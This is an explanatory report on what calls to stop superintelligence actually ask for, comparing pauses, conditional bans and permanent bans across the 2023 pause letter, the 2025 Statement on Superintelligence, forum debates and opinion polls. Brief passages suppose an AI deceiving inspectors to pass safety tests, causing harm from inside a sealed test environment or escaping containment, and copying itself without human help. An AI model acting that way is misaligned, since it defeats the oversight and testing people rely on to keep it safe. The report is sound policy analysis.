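# Delay or Permanent Ban: What Calls to Stop Superintelligence Ask For

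## What a pause, a conditional ban and a permanent ban each ask for

Superintelligence (also called artificial superintelligence, or ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but several leading AI companies say they are trying to build it. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and some legislators have asked governments to stop them, mostly because they fear that people would lose control of such a system, which could lead to human extinction. Their slogans include "pause AI" and "ban superintelligence". Early in December 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress both to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

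Neither verb specifies whether or when the stop would end. Defenders of the campaigns often say that serious advocates of AI safety want to delay superintelligence until people can control it, not prevent it for ever. That is the claim under test. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, made a version of it in November 2025 in a podcast debate published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball had helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark argued that engineers are closer to knowing how to build superintelligence than how to control it, and that the remedy is to make sure that "no one is allowed to build it before it can be controlled".

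Some of the most pessimistic writers in the field also want the stop to end one day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want a ban on the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Yet the page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* on the book's companion site opens with "No" and calls a permanent regime a poor choice even if it were feasible. They would prefer to hold AI back, perhaps for several decades, while biotechnology produces human researchers far smarter than today's, who might get superintelligence right on the first attempt. A "delay" can therefore mean six months or a wait that outlasts the career of everyone now working on the problem.

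### Superintelligence, alignment and control

Definitions of superintelligence agree in the middle and differ at the edges. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 2025 concerns systems that outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A 2026 paper on the incentives of states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, counts only "economically relevant domains". (Since an executive order of 29 September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, with no change to the legal definition, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), so a federal document on the subject may concern nothing cleverer than a spam filter.)

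The exact definition of superintelligence matters once somebody has to write a law. Ball's main complaint in the debate was that a statute would cover systems most people would want. He imagined an AI that has settled the open problems of mathematics, writes better code and legal argument than any person and speeds up AI research itself, and he saw nothing inherently dangerous in it. Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence at all. Regulators would name the harms that society refuses to accept, and a company would have to show independent experts that its system will not cause them. For a very powerful system, that would include showing that people can keep it under control. This avoids the drafting problem, but Ball pointed out that Tegmark had described a licensing regime for frontier AI, and Tegmark did not object.

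Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its makers, or humanity, intend. Control is people's ability to direct, correct and shut down the system, whatever its aims. An aligned system may still be impossible to shut down, and a misaligned one may do little damage as long as people can shut it down.

The claim under test mentions only control, and many advocates ask for more. The campaign group PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that it wants provably safe AI and democratic control over it. The signatories of the 2025 statement want a prohibition "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. The essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* lists problems that would remain even after engineers had solved alignment, including permanent mass unemployment, AI-enabled coups and the welfare of AI systems, and describes a moratorium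 as a way to gain time for all of them. Someone who wants all of these problems solved before a moratorium ends is asking for more than control, but not for a permanent ban. The claim could therefore be false even if no advocate wants superintelligence banned for ever.

### Four kinds of rule

A pause, or moratorium, is a stop on some AI development that is meant to end on a set date or when a condition is met. A closed fishing season, for example, ends on a set date whether or not the fish have recovered. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause on training any model larger than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) explains that other AI research and products already on the market would continue.

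Even people who all think AI is dangerous disagree about what a "pause" means. The blogger Scott Alexander summed up a debate among such people in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Some meant a "surgical" pause, which would begin just before AI becomes dangerous and last as long as the leader's head start allows. If China were two years behind, for example, the West could stop for slightly less than two years. Others meant a stop that lasts until governments have set up an agency to inspect new models, and still others meant a total stop.

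A conditional ban is a prohibition that stays in force until stated conditions are met. For example, the law bars a new drug from sale until trials show that it is safe and that it works. Conditional bans and open-ended pauses overlap, and they differ mainly in what is expected to follow. People who call for a pause usually assume that work will resume, whereas a conditional ban can stand indefinitely if the evidence never arrives. Despite its name, PauseAI asks for a conditional ban. Its 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, says that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless" people know how to keep them safe, and the word "unless" allows for the possibility that they are never built.

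A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. Tegmark's example in the debate was the hydrogen bomb, which a private citizen may not buy, whatever their character or safety plan. A bill in the US Congress proposes this type of ban for superintelligence. A permanent ban can still be revoked. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how such agreements might end, notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration but lets any party leave on three months' notice if it cites extraordinary events. Under the general law of treaties, the parties to any agreement can also end it if they all consent. But the text of a permanent ban sets no terms for lifting it, so supporters of lifting it must win a new political decision without an agreed standard to appeal to.

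Under safe development, companies keep building more capable AI and the law requires safeguards at each step, much as a carmaker may release a faster model every year if it has seat belts and passes crash tests. Tegmark thinks this suits most AI, but he objects to how the car rules came about, with seat belts required only after people had died. He argued that this sequence works only for technologies where society can survive the first mistake. Another option is to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, want to spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

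### Control before deployment, or control before development

A ban on superintelligence "until people can control it" could require control before a system is deployed (put to use) or before it is developed (built at all). If control is required only before deployment, a company may train a system it cannot yet control, study it in a sealed facility and keep trying to control it. Requiring control before development forbids that training.

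Tegmark used two models of regulation within a few minutes of each other, and presented both as the ordinary way to regulate an industry. In the first, a drug company may synthesise a compound and test it on animals and then on volunteers, but it needs approval to sell it. In the second, he said, a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must first show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Applied to superintelligence, the drug model would let a company build the system before seeking approval, while the reactor model would require it to show beforehand that the risk was low enough.

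Under the drug model, the test itself may be dangerous. Alexander writes that some people reject the model because an AI might deliberately deceive the inspectors into passing it, or might be powerful enough to do harm from inside a walled-off test environment before it is approved. Defining "deployment" as public release would also leave a gap, because companies use models internally before they release them, and AI research is one of the most valuable internal uses. A company could use a system that it does not control to design the next one, and that one to design another (recursive self-improvement), without legally deploying any of them.

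Ball's objection to the reactor model is harder to answer than his point about definitions. He said that nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, and that somebody has to build at least large parts of it and put them in a constrained setting. If he is right, a ban on development would block the evidence needed to lift it. Exempting one approved group would let that work go ahead, but it would also give the group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which Ball considers dangerous too. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, the futurist David Wood (2024) considers the same arrangement and adds that even an ultra-secure site might fail to contain what its builders had made.

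Reactor engineers avoid Ball's problem because they have a theory that lets them calculate how a core will behave before anyone builds it. Wood asks for the equivalent in AI, a "science of intelligence" that would predict what a new system can do before anyone switches it on, and he concedes that present understanding is rudimentary. Until something like it exists, advocates of control before development need to explain where the evidence will come from. Weaker systems could supply some of it, but people dispute whether lessons from them would apply to a system much smarter than its testers.

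Tegmark's sentence uses the word "build", and the 2025 statement concerns development, so both ask for more than the drug comparison suggests.

### Five questions for every proposal

After the 2023 debate, one participant, David Manheim, remarked on how misleading its terms had been. He thought many opponents were opposing something that supporters had never proposed. The following questions therefore distinguish the proposals better than their labels do.

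1. What would the rule stop? Wood distinguishes a halt on particular steps that could lead to superintelligence from a halt on every general improvement in AI. PauseAI's demand reaches well below superintelligence, to any general-purpose system more powerful than today's largest, though it would leave almost all existing AI legal.

2. How long would the stop last? Some proposals name a number of months or years. Others give only a guess, like the 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would postpone superintelligence until safeguards exist, "potentially decades".

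3. What ends it, and who judges? Finke rates possible exit conditions and finds an awkward trade-off. Anyone can verify that a date has passed, but the date says little about whether the danger has. Progress in safety research tracks the danger much better, and governments would find it harder to agree that enough progress had occurred. A council of experts could rule on the matter, if governments were willing to be bound by people who might weigh the risks differently. The severity of the condition counts too. Finke observes that many AI developers treat provably safe AI as intractable, and if they are right, a ban that waits for proof is permanent in all but name.

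4. What happens if nobody acts? Two proposals can share an exit condition and have opposite defaults. Under Finke's own plan a new body would spend five years drafting the conditions for loosening the limits, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Under the wording of the 2025 statement, disagreement keeps the prohibition in place.

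5. What research may continue? Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, which argues for a generous exemption. Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for a narrow one: they expect that studying how current models work would show people how to build much more efficient AI long before it showed them how to align it.

The rule on new drugs is a conditional ban. It prohibits sale but not research, and it has no end date. A regulator lifts the ban for one drug at a time after reading the trial results, and if the company never submits any, that drug stays off the market permanently. The rule doesn't amount to a permanent ban on new drugs, because companies do submit results and regulators do approve drugs. A conditional ban on superintelligence would work the same way only if someone could produce the equivalent of a successful trial.

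### Who counts as serious

The claim under test is about "serious" advocates, and that word can make it impossible to refute. If someone names an advocate who wants superintelligence banned forever, a defender of the claim can reply that no serious person would want that, and can dismiss every later example the same way. Philosophers call this move "no true Scotsman", after Antony Flew's story of a man who maintains that no Scotsman would do a certain thing and, on hearing of one who did, decides that he was no true Scotsman. Someone who defends the claim this way is describing only how they use the word "serious", not what advocates want.

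Finke cites Anthony Aguirre as an author who thinks certain levels of AI capability should never be developed. How far that description fits Aguirre can be checked against his own writings. But he co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and is its executive director, so it would be odd to dismiss him as a counter-example by saying he isn't a serious person.

We should decide who counts as a serious advocate before looking at what they want. This report counts published proposals by researchers, established organisations and legislators. It excludes placards, anonymous posts and stray remarks in interviews, whichever side they would help. One proposal for a permanent ban would be enough to refute the claim that no serious advocate wants one. Testing the milder claim, that most want only a delay, requires counting the proposals.

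It is better to classify a call by its text than by its signers' views, since people sign the same sentence for different reasons. The AI researcher Stuart Russell signed the 2025 statement and described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". The actor Stephen Fry also signed it, and called superintelligence "a frontier too far", something that people could by definition neither understand nor control. Both quotes come from the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). On Fry's view, it is hard to see how the condition for lifting the prohibition could ever be met, but the text he signed includes that condition, so it counts as a conditional ban. Likewise, a bill with no end date and no exit condition counts as a permanent ban, even if its sponsor points out that a later legislature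 could repeal it, since that is true of any law.

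## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include every major developer. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The institute's staff wrote the text with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories early on, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000. Nate Soares also signed, although he and Yudkowsky ask for far more in their later book.

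The letter proposed two jobs for the six months. Companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers set up specialist regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. In its answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute conceded that the second job would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. It mainly hoped that companies racing one another would stop and agree on how to proceed more safely.

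The letter calls for a pause of "at least" six months, which sets a minimum but no maximum. It names no body to decide when the pause is over and includes no instruction for what happens if the protocols are unfinished after six months. It also gives no length for the government moratorium.

One sentence in the letter says that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. As law, this would be a conditional ban, which could last much longer than six months. A forum commenter who claimed to speak at least partly for the institute later read the letter this way, and argued that nobody should lift a pause without positive evidence that the risk had gone. But the institute told people who feared that other countries would catch up that six months is too short for that, which is reassuring only if the pause lasts about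 six months.

The letter's precedents also leave it unclear whether the pause would end. The signatories wrote that society has "hit pause" on other dangerous technologies, and a footnote lists human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics, which few people expect to resume. Still, the letter as a whole calls for a pause, though it leaves the terms for ending it vague. It looks forward to AI development continuing on safer terms and closes with the hope of a long "AI summer".

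Critics said the letter fed the hype about AI, drew attention away from the harm existing systems were already doing, and would give rivals abroad an advantage. Some asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. Others mocked the six-month length because nobody had explained what so short a delay would achieve.

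### Yudkowsky's "indefinite and worldwide" halt

On 29 March TIME published a reply by Yudkowsky. He thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but he had not signed the letter because it asked for too little. He wanted a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train AI and track every such chip sold. They would also cap training compute and gradually lower the cap, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should be willing to destroy it from the air.

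An indefinite strike has no fixed end, but the workers still expect to go back to work. Yudkowsky's reasons fit that sense of "indefinite". He predicts that everyone will die if somebody builds a too-powerful AI "under present conditions", but he writes that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given enough precision, preparation and new scientific insight. AI took more than 60 years to reach its 2023 abilities, and he thinks making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long, which means thirty years or more.

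But Yudkowsky does not say in the article what finding would allow training to restart, or who would make it. The only part of his plan that changes over time is the compute ceiling, and it can only be lowered. A bill that copied his list would therefore be a permanent ban. However, his argument for the halt would no longer apply if people learned how to build superintelligence safely, so the article is better read as a call for a very long delay.

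Yudkowsky meant something close to "until alignment is solved", but he did not expect today's researchers to solve it. The only exemption he would consider was for AI that works purely on biology and has never trained on text from the internet. He explained the next day that he hoped such work would help make people more intelligent, so he was already thinking of the plan he and Soares later set out, which was to wait for smarter researchers.

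People who did want to rule out such AI for ever noticed the difference. H.F., who argued on a forum around January 2024 for a future without it, remarked that even Yudkowsky would not go so far as to say that nobody should ever develop it. The post is anonymous, but it shows how a sympathetic reader understood him. (H.F. soon decided that permanently halting technological progress was unrealistic.)

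*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* proposed bombing data centres, and a commenter on the forum copy objected to a prominent figure calling for pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. Another noted that the article had come up at a White House press briefing. Yudkowsky clarified on 31 March that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that states should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre by conventional means even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He did not expect any of this to become policy.

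### What should start a pause, and what should end it

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, held a week-long debate on pausing AI, which Scott Alexander later summarized. One contributor distinguished three kinds of pause.

Under a conditional pause, developers carry on until tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. A test might measure whether the model can copy itself and keep itself running without human help. If it completed, say, 80% of the necessary tasks with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop until it could show that the associated risks would not arise. ("Conditional" here refers to how the stop begins, whereas a conditional ban gets its name from how it ends.)

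An unconditional temporary pause starts immediately, whatever the tests show, and is usually a compute limit. As in Yudkowsky's plan, the limit has to fall as algorithms improve. The pause ends when governments replace it with other rules, or when the limit gets so low that somebody illegally builds the system.

An unconditional permanent pause would stop all progress towards general AI. It would cover large training runs and the research that makes them cheaper or unnecessary, including new model designs, new training algorithms, better chips, and even studies of how existing models behave.

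The contributor recommended a conditional stop, arguing that safety researchers would have more powerful models to study by the time it came, and that many more people would support a rule against building very dangerous systems than a ban on everything above GPT-4. Another participant replied that nobody can say in advance how much danger is too much, and that treaties take years to negotiate. This participant therefore wanted governments to ban very large models first and relax the ban once there is a regulator that can judge them.

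The same contributor thought a permanent stop might be the best outcome, reasoning that a world able to agree on one could probably deal with its other problems too, and that people could obtain many of AI's benefits more slowly by their own efforts. The contributor then set the option aside because hardly anyone considered it realistic.

In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Rob Bensinger (2023) defended even a short, voluntary pause because a few extra months might give governments time to act. Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, wanted a "global multi-decade pause" in which to prepare. A participant answered that companies certain of restarting in six months would spend the time building data centres and collecting data, then put everything they had learned into one larger model. The same spending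 would be a gamble if they did not know whether a regulator would ever approve that model. On this argument, a pause restrains companies more when its end is uncertain, but that uncertainty also makes people fear that the pause will never end.

Others opposed any general pause. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) predicted that alignment research would stagnate without new models to test ideas on, and that false speculation would become accepted opinion. It also argued that a pause obeyed only by careful developers would let careless ones gain on them. Ball later objected to a ban on development on grounds similar to the first prediction.

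The word "pause" caused some of the confusion. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a later post on the same forum, recommends dropping it because people use it both for slowing AI to buy time and for a lasting moratorium that is itself the goal. One reader of the post would accept a moratorium of years or decades, "but only if we eventually lift it". This reader thought a permanent one would require either an end to scientific progress or constant surveillance of all people and computers. Another participant disagreed and thought a moratorium lasting well beyond decades would be very desirable if feasible.

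### The charge that advocates hid their aims

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI company, and had publicly called for a stop. The two had discussed moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, and reported hearing the same reasoning too often. The reasoning was that a halt to progress towards general AI would be best but was not feasible, and that anyone who asked for it would lose the credibility needed to win smaller measures. The people who reasoned this way asked only for the smaller measures and kept quiet about preferring a halt, which Leahy and Gabe called lying.

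Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to stop developing more capable models if they reach a given level of danger before it has matching safeguards. Leahy and Gabe alleged that many people endorsed these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped. They accused Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the idea, of "the loudest silence".

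Leahy and Gabe thought that public proposals made serious advocates sound more moderate than they are, whereas defenders of today's campaigns argue that talk of bans makes them sound more extreme. But even the hidden belief that Leahy and Gabe describe is that progress should stop *now*. Someone can believe that and still want progress to restart one day.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), posted on the forum the same day as *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Christiano wrote that a global, long-lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some chip production would reduce the risk more than company policies could. He did not want it to be the only option, because it would be costly and politically difficult, and a pause in the West alone might drive development to countries with laxer rules. In the comments on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, he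 added that he did not think he had ever hidden his views.

Three days later, Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. His ideal pause would cover investment in more capable general AI, the production of chips for large training runs, and major improvements in algorithms. It would end when it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before developers went past that point. He thought this cycle might reasonably last decades or more. But he promoted responsible scaling policies instead, because people who did not share his fears could support them too.

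Karnofsky's account supports part of the charge, because he wanted more than he was campaigning for and wrote the post after several people had urged him to be explicit. It also shows that he wanted a long, conditional pause with a stated way to end it. Another commenter offered to press a magic button that would stop all progress towards general AI for 50 years. Christiano did not say what would end his "long-lasting" pause. None of the three asked for a permanent ban, though people hiding that wish would have been the least likely to mention it.

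Other readers disputed the word "lying". One compared the people accused to someone who wants a $20 minimum wage but campaigns for $15, which is honest as long as they don't deny preferring $20. Another asked whether most staff at AI companies and Open Philanthropy really believed that progress should stop, and worried that accusers would mistake honest disagreement for dishonesty. Leahy and Gabe had not named anyone who had confided such a belief to them. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two, rejected the defence that lies of omission are not lies.

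The most specific testimony came from a commenter who had interviewed people in policy jobs while evaluating a grant. The commenter believed that many of them worried most about AI taking control but talked to officials about bioweapons designed with AI, because these were easier to take seriously, and that they pressed newcomers to be equally discreet. This is one person's impression of which danger they mentioned, and it gives no reason to think that they secretly wanted a permanent ban.

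By then the six months had passed without a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but OpenAI had not agreed to stop. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter asked for as a fallback. Companies kept training models and later released many that were more powerful than GPT-4. Since no pause began, nobody had to decide when it should end. The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence includes the conditions for ending the prohibition it calls for.

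## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a successor to its 2023 pause letter. In its one-sentence operative text, signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. The statement gives no dates, whereas the 2023 letter set a minimum number of months for the pause but was vague about how it would end.

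The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, an AI adviser to the Pope, and people who rarely sign anything together, such as Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement later reached 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on the campaign group Ekō's site. Tegmark said he had invited the chief executives of all the leading US AI companies and that none signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both signed a 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but did not ask anyone to stop building anything.

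### What the wording requires

The statement calls for a prohibition but doesn't specify a legislature, a country or a penalty. Tegmark left these details out on purpose. He thinks lawyers and experts can settle them once there is political will for a ban, and he pointed out that campaigners demanded an end to child labour before anybody had defined "child" or "labour".

The prohibition covers "the development of superintelligence". The preamble defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". A system that beat everyone at most tasks but was hopeless at a few would meet the second definition and perhaps not the first. Neither definition settles the harder problem of when development begins, since a company that trains a slightly better general model may or may not be taking the last step to superintelligence.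 One critic refused to sign for this reason, arguing that nobody can separate work on superintelligence from work on AI in general, and that a ban would push companies and countries into working in secret.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed the statement and, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interpreted it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He added that the statement's loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI companies in that time. This argument becomes less reassuring as AI improves.

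The phrase "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Similarly, a life sentence with a ten-year minimum rules out release before ten years but does not guarantee it afterwards. Someone who wants superintelligence banned even after both conditions are met could therefore sign the statement in good conscience, so a signature is not evidence that the signatory wants only a delay. The press release replaces the phrase with "until", which most people would take to mean that the ban ends once the conditions hold.

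The scientific condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not merely that it could be. The condition would fail if they all accepted that a safe method exists but doubted that a company in a hurry would follow it. The institute did not specify how broad the consensus must be, which scientists count, or who would announce it. Such a consensus does not seem close. According to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a different question, but people who want to slow down today's systems are unlikely to vouch for the safety of far more powerful ones.

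"Strong public buy-in" is a separate condition for lifting the prohibition. Suppose that in 2040 engineers convince every specialist that they can build a superintelligence people can control. Voters who expect it to take their jobs, or who distrust the company that would own it, could still oppose it, and the prohibition would stay. Saying that the signatories want to wait "until people can control it" therefore omits one of their two conditions.

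Some signatories raised objections that would still apply if the control problem were solved. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore described smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control as dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Bengio, by contrast, described the research needed "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests that he expects it to be reached. Hardin published all three statements in the same press release.

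Even some people who liked the scientific condition objected to the public one. One sympathetic reader would happily have signed a statement with the scientific condition alone, but after decades in California was sceptical of direct democracy and did not want a critical decision to depend on polls or a vote. The reader accepted that the text does not require a referendum, though it is hard to see how else anyone would demonstrate public buy-in. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions, and concluded that the ban would last "more or less forever". Mobile phones are a poor example, because billions of people bought one. But those people could try a phone, or watch a neighbour use one, before deciding, whereas the public would have to approve of superintelligence before anyone had built it.

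### One text, many labels

Tegmark told the press that "experts want to ban it". In the same press release, Stuart Russell denied that it was a ban and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. These descriptions are closer than they sound, because Tegmark regards US drug law as a strict ban on medicines that have not passed clinical trials, and Russell could call the same law a safety requirement. Tegmark's description omits both of the statement's conditions, and Russell's omits public buy-in. Drug law has no counterpart to public buy-in, since regulators do not ask voters whether they want a new drug.

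Mowshowitz's "for now" fits his own position, which is that nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of extinction or loss of control is very low, though not zero. It is too optimistic as a description of the statement, because it implies an end that the signatories did not promise. He also insisted that the statement does not call for a pause, since companies could go on building ordinary AI. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction, nonetheless described the 2025 statement as a "superintelligence moratorium", a term that also suggests a temporary stop.

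News outlets changed what the statement asked for as well as its label. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* described a call for a "global slowdown", but the statement contains neither "global" nor "pause" and would let companies develop anything short of superintelligence as fast as they liked. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported a call for a ban until the technology "can be deployed safely". Under that version, a company could build a superintelligence if it kept it in the laboratory. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* was closer to the statement, reporting a ban on development and both conditions for lifting it. (Transformer disclosed that the institute funds its publisher.) At the other extreme, Sriram Krishnan, a White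 House adviser on AI, called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

Someone who heard only "ban" would have had some reason to think the signatories wanted superintelligence banned for good, unlike someone who heard only "for now." Tegmark's own sound bite encouraged the belief that they wanted a permanent ban.

### The 64 percent

The institute released a poll alongside the statement. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online and by text message between 29 September and 5 October for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", defined as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. The description listed scientific discoveries and better logistics, but also strategic planning that could outmanoeuvre human organisations.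 It mentioned that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Reading about such a short timeline may have made some respondents more cautious.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 73% of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 5% wanted it developed "as quickly as possible". Sixty-four percent thought that companies should either wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable or never develop it.

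The 64% combines two groups. Transformer reported that 30% of adults wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, and 34% wanted it developed only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Bryson Gillette called both groups "not bought in". The press release said the whole 64% believed superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and Mowshowitz took the figure to mean that 64% agreed with the statement. The Center for AI Safety was more careful, and wrote that about two in three adults think nobody should create superintelligence, "at least" until it is proven safe.

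The poll shows that most Americans opposed building superhuman AI under the conditions of 2025, but not that most favored a delay. About a third chose delay and almost as many chose "never", and both groups would have kept a ban in place that year. With a margin of error of two points on each figure, the groups are close to the same size. Far fewer people wanted to permanently rule out expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals. For that, 17% said never and 40% said to wait.

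The split also allows a rough test of the public condition. If scientists reached their consensus and that satisfied everyone who wanted to wait for safety, those 34% would join the 16% who already accepted development through normal business or at full speed, for a total of half the population. Adding the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous brings the total to about two-thirds. The 30% who said never would still be opposed unless they changed their minds. Some probably would, since saying "never" in a survey commits them to nothing and none of them had seen the evidence. The institute has not said what percentage would count as *strong* buy-in, so it is unclear whether 50% or 66% would be enough.

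Tegmark subtracted the 5% from 100% and announced that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That 95% includes the undecided and the roughly one in ten who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI in the normal course of business. The 73% support for slow development also needs careful reading, because respondents rated each approach separately and could support several. On another item, 64% backed an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 37% of the sample must have supported both. Many respondents evidently did not distinguish between stopping and going slowly, a distinction that advocates argue about at length.

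### What the 2026 polls add

Several organisations asked Americans about superintelligence in 2026, but the published results do not separate "never" from "not until it is safe" as the 2025 poll did. The most relevant result comes from AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 82% agreed that companies should refrain from building AI smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", and 8% disagreed. Someone who wants a permanent ban could also agree with that statement, and leaving out a counter-argument, as this question did, tends to inflate agreement.

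When the same voters had to choose between policies, they preferred mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models to a ban by 66% to 21%, but preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. The ban would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build anything more powerful than existing systems, and would have allowed such systems only after research had proved them safe. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the second result as a rejection of unregulated AI rather than a call for prohibition. That seems right, but the poll isn't evidence against the statement. The proposed ban covered every more powerful system, including many that fall far short of superintelligence, and because it was explicitly temporary, the poll didn't measure support for a permanent one.

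In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a permanent ban, and Common Dreams reported 68% in favour and 25% against. The question combined the ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, following the plan of Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, so respondents who liked the pause but had doubts about a permanent ban could not answer separately on each. Bryson Gillette returned to the subject late that month, and 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Here too, those opposed could have meant either "not yet" or "not ever".

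Two broader polls suggest that public buy-in is not close, though neither included a direct question about it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported a survey in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

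### Can anyone show that it is safe without building it?

Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary, his core objection was that nobody can prove superintelligence is safe without first building it, an argument he later made in a debate with Tegmark. He argued that the law would therefore have to exempt somebody, so a ban "until safe" would lead to a "sanctioned venue and institution" for building what it prohibits. He expected this institution to be global, because a ban in one country would only move the work elsewhere, and he feared the power it would hold.

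Ball then said that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written "we shouldn't do this ever", because he objected to "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the statement and had assumed that the conditions were there to make it more appealing to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about how he would have reacted.

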